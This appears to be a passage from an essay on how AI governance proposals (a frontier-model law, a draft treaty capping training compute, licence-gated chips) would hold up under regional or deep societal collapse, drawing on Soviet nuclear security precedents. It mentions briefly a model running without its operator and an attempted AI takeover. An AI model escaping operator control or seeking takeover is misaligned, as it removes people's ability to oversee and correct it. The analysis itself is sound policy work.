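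*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that would need many more officials. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models and could block a training run as well as a release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much like bank examiners (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. Anthropic has adopted a small version of this limit and waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company could continue that practice without a government, but its rivals would have no duty to do the same.

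Amodei also thinks federal law should set a minimum and leave American states free to go further in most areas. He doesn't mention collapse, but this would let California keep enforcing its own law if the federal agency stopped working. However, he prefers limits based on what a model can do rather than on how much computing a company uses. Capability limits would be harder to enforce after a loss of experts, because few people can test a frontier model well and it is much easier to learn to count chips.

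Export controls stop companies from selling chips or chipmaking machines to certain buyers without a licence. They depend on customs officers and on a few countries making nearly all advanced chips. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on China while the two countries cooperate on safety. If the exporting country's customs service stopped working, chips from abandoned data centres could go to whoever paid most.

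*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest proposal. It is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty bans training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site before they start. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

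Under the draft treaty, a country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The draft has no clause for a country that stops functioning without withdrawing.

### A negotiated pause in each reference case

No such treaty is in force, and Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". We can therefore only infer how a pause would fare in a collapse, mostly from the terms of the draft.

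A supply shock could make a pause easier to verify. The coalition would normally have to find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how people used them all. Suppose factories make 5 million chips a year. If 1% of them go missing, a cheat could collect 50,000 a year, enough for a large secret data centre. Once the factories stop, the cheat can't get new chips this way, and any it already has will gradually wear out.

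Some of the draft's rules would work badly in a shortage. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Technicians short of chips would want to build one good server out of two broken ones. Inspectors would have to allow this quickly, or technicians would do it secretly.

The cause of the shortage also affects the chance of an agreement. *AI Ascendancy* (Schaub, Sreedharan and Zhang, 2024) describes a scenario for 2040 in which the chip supply chain collapses during a global conflict. Countries at war would be unlikely to let in each other's inspectors, even if there were few chips to count. If an earthquake in Taiwan caused the shortage instead, the chance of agreement would be much better.

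A regional collapse might remove one party to an agreement while another survived. If China's government failed, for example, the United States might feel safe enough to keep pausing, or might see no reason to accept limits without a partner. The United States would still have competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, they expected another country to catch up in perhaps two years.

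The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, acts only by consensus. If either country could no longer vote or send inspectors, the Council could not approve training runs above 10^22 calculations, so none could legally begin. That would be a safe result, but the Council would also be unable to approve surprise inspections of suspected secret sites.

The limits on training would also become outdated. The treaty's director-general can lower them in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over five years, that is a factor of

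3^5 = 243.

A model that once took 10^24 calculations would then take about 4 × 10^21, too few to need permission. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but researchers would be hard to police in a region without a government.

Military force would need the least cooperation. If a member has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft lets it act alone as a last resort, including by sabotage or air strikes. The Council is supposed to review each case afterwards, but with the Council deadlocked, a government could bomb a data centre in a failed state without any official body judging whether its evidence was credible.

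After a deep collapse, nobody could enforce the treaty, but there would also be little AI development for it to restrict. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need to run continuously for about two years to reach 10^24 calculations, and few survivors could keep them powered that long. The danger would return when industry did, perhaps centuries later, in countries that had never signed the treaty. A surviving copy might give them some ideas, though its numbers would probably be useless.

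### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Scher and colleagues also list options that rely less on inspectors. The United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

In one possible design, a licence is a short message signed with a secret digital key. A protected part of the chip checks the signature and then allows a set number of calculations. Once the chip has used them up, it stops or slows down until someone loads a new licence. Scher and colleagues think secure chip controls would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be ready within months.

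If the licensing body disappeared, the chips would run until their licences were used up. An army that seized a data centre might be able to use it for three months instead of many years. This limit would be valuable protection against a powerful model running without its operator. But chips that helped doctors read scans or engineers repair the grid would also stop, when people needed them most.

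A licence that limits the number of calculations a chip can do, rather than how long it can run, could reduce this harm. Suppose the licence covers as many calculations as the chip can do in 90 days of full use. A town that used its chips at a twentieth of that rate could run them for almost five years. If the licence instead expired after 90 days, lighter use would not extend it. However, 90 days of full use might be enough for a thief to train a dangerous model. A smaller allowance would reduce that risk but make recovery harder.

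It also matters how many licensing bodies have to agree. Suppose there are three, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in a crisis. If a chip needs approval from all of them, the chance that licensing stops is

1 − 0.95^3,

or about 14%. If any two are enough, the chance is

3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3,

or about 0.7%. But then no country could stop the chips by itself, and a government that distrusted the other two might insist on that power. A war could also disable several bodies at once.

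Another compromise would be to require licences only for large clusters. Eight H100s can hold an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, so exempting clusters of up to 16 would cover most emergency uses. Engineers would have to stop people from secretly combining many small clusters.

### What happened to the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for securing dangerous technology in a failing state is the breakup of the Soviet Union into fifteen countries in December 1991. More than 3,000 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and weapons scientists soon went months without pay. The breakup was much milder than a deep collapse, because the trains still ran and the military in Moscow kept control of the launch codes.

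A month earlier, the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Congress provided roughly similar amounts in most of the next twenty years. The money paid for secure railway wagons, storage containers, better fences and equipment for cutting up missiles. By the end of 1996, all the warheads in the other three countries had gone to Russia. By 2012, the programme's tally had reached more than 7,600 deactivated warheads and over 900 destroyed intercontinental missiles. Treaties already required many of these cuts, but without American money the countries could hardly have afforded to make them so quickly.

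Diplomats also had to settle who was responsible for the weapons. In May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to take on the Soviet Union's duties under START, its main arms-reduction treaty with the United States. Ukraine gave up its warheads partly in return for promises to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022. A future government might therefore want more than promises before giving up its AI chips.

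Project Sapphire was a much smaller operation. In 1993, officials in Kazakhstan told American diplomats about a store of highly enriched uranium at a metal factory, left over from a Soviet submarine programme. About 600 kilograms, enough for at least twenty bombs, were in a warehouse with a padlock on the door. In autumn 1994, about thirty Americans spent several weeks packing the uranium into containers. Military aircraft flew it to Delaware, and lorries took it on to Tennessee. Kazakhstan received roughly $25 million in money and goods.

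The scientists were harder to secure because they could go wherever someone offered them work. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 to pay weapons scientists for peaceful research. Over about fifteen years, it spent more than $800 million on projects that employed some 70,000 people, or around $11,000 per person. Scher and colleagues mention that a separate American law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists.

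The grants seem to have helped. In 2005 Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian scientists, about a fifth of whom said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Survey answers may differ from what people would actually do, though, and some of the money went to the wrong people. In 2007 the congressional auditor GAO found that more than half the scientists paid by a related programme had never claimed any experience with such weapons.

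### Why AI would be harder to secure

The table compares the conditions that helped in the 1990s with what a regional breakdown might leave. The entries about AI are inferences.

| What helped | Soviet nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A working outside power | The United States had money, engineers and aircraft to spare | The best-placed helper might be a rival that wanted the models for itself |
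| Successor governments | Four states could sign agreements and guard sites | There might be no government, and private companies own most of the equipment |
| A limited number of sites | Most warheads and uranium were at known military or industrial sites | Large data centres are easy to find; drives and small clusters are not |
| Material that nobody can copy | Uranium in Tennessee was no longer in Kazakhstan | Removing one copy of a model leaves all the others |

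The most important difference between nuclear material and model weights is probably that weights can be copied. In 1992 an engineer at a nuclear institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The danger from that theft ended when the police recovered the uranium. Recovering a drive of stolen model weights might not end the danger, because the thief could have kept another copy.

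Biological weapons are a closer comparison in this respect, because someone can grow a new stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. The Nunn-Lugar programme dismantled a huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to American inspectors, so outsiders could not be sure which samples the laboratories still held.

Chips are more like uranium in that an outside power could buy, guard or remove them. It could also employ the researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $100,000 a year would cost $500 million, not much more than Nunn-Lugar cost in a typical year. But many would get better offers from AI companies elsewhere. And the United States, which paid for most of the work in the 1990s, would itself need help if the breakdown happened there.

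### Whether survivors would be more careful

Even if people learned from surviving records that advanced AI was possible and dangerous, they might not make better rules. Whether they did would depend largely on how well societies remember disasters.

A country can learn quickly if the danger is recent and its government works. South Korea handled an outbreak of MERS badly in 2015, then reformed its testing and tracing systems. When Covid-19 arrived five years later, South Korea had tests in wide use within weeks. William MacAskill doubts that the 1918 flu pandemic did anything to prepare people for Covid-19, although a commenter replied that experience of earlier pandemics had helped scientists make vaccines quickly. Both could be right, since scientific knowledge can accumulate while the public forgets.

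Václav Fanta and colleagues found similar forgetting in a 2019 study of villages near the Vltava river in the Czech lands, which covered about nine centuries. After a great flood, people founded new settlements further from the water, but about a generation later they were building close to the river again. Modern Americans may forget even faster. The economist Justin Gallagher found that their purchases of flood insurance rise after a flood but return to their usual level within about nine years.

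A written warning can last longer. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, a stone from the 1930s bears a warning not to build houses below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their homes. But that warning is short, and people can follow it by building on higher ground. To follow rules on AI, survivors would have to give up wealth, medical help and perhaps an advantage over their enemies.

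Survivors might also draw the wrong lesson about AI. After a nuclear war they would fear nuclear weapons, and after a pandemic they would fear disease. If AI had been useful until the power failed, they might mostly remember it as something they had lost and wanted back. An attempted AI takeover would be a much clearer warning that AI can be dangerous.

People sometimes act before a disaster. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to avoid some especially dangerous genetic experiments, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite. Those biologists worked in a fairly small field, in rich countries at peace. Survivors of a collapse would probably be poorer, more divided and, if Brian Tomasik is right about war, in more of a hurry.

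Better rules would be most likely after a fairly short disruption that AI had visibly caused, in countries that still had working governments. After a deep collapse, nobody who remembered AI would be alive when people built it again. The people rebuilding it would have to create inspectors, courts and some trust between rivals while also building the data centres.
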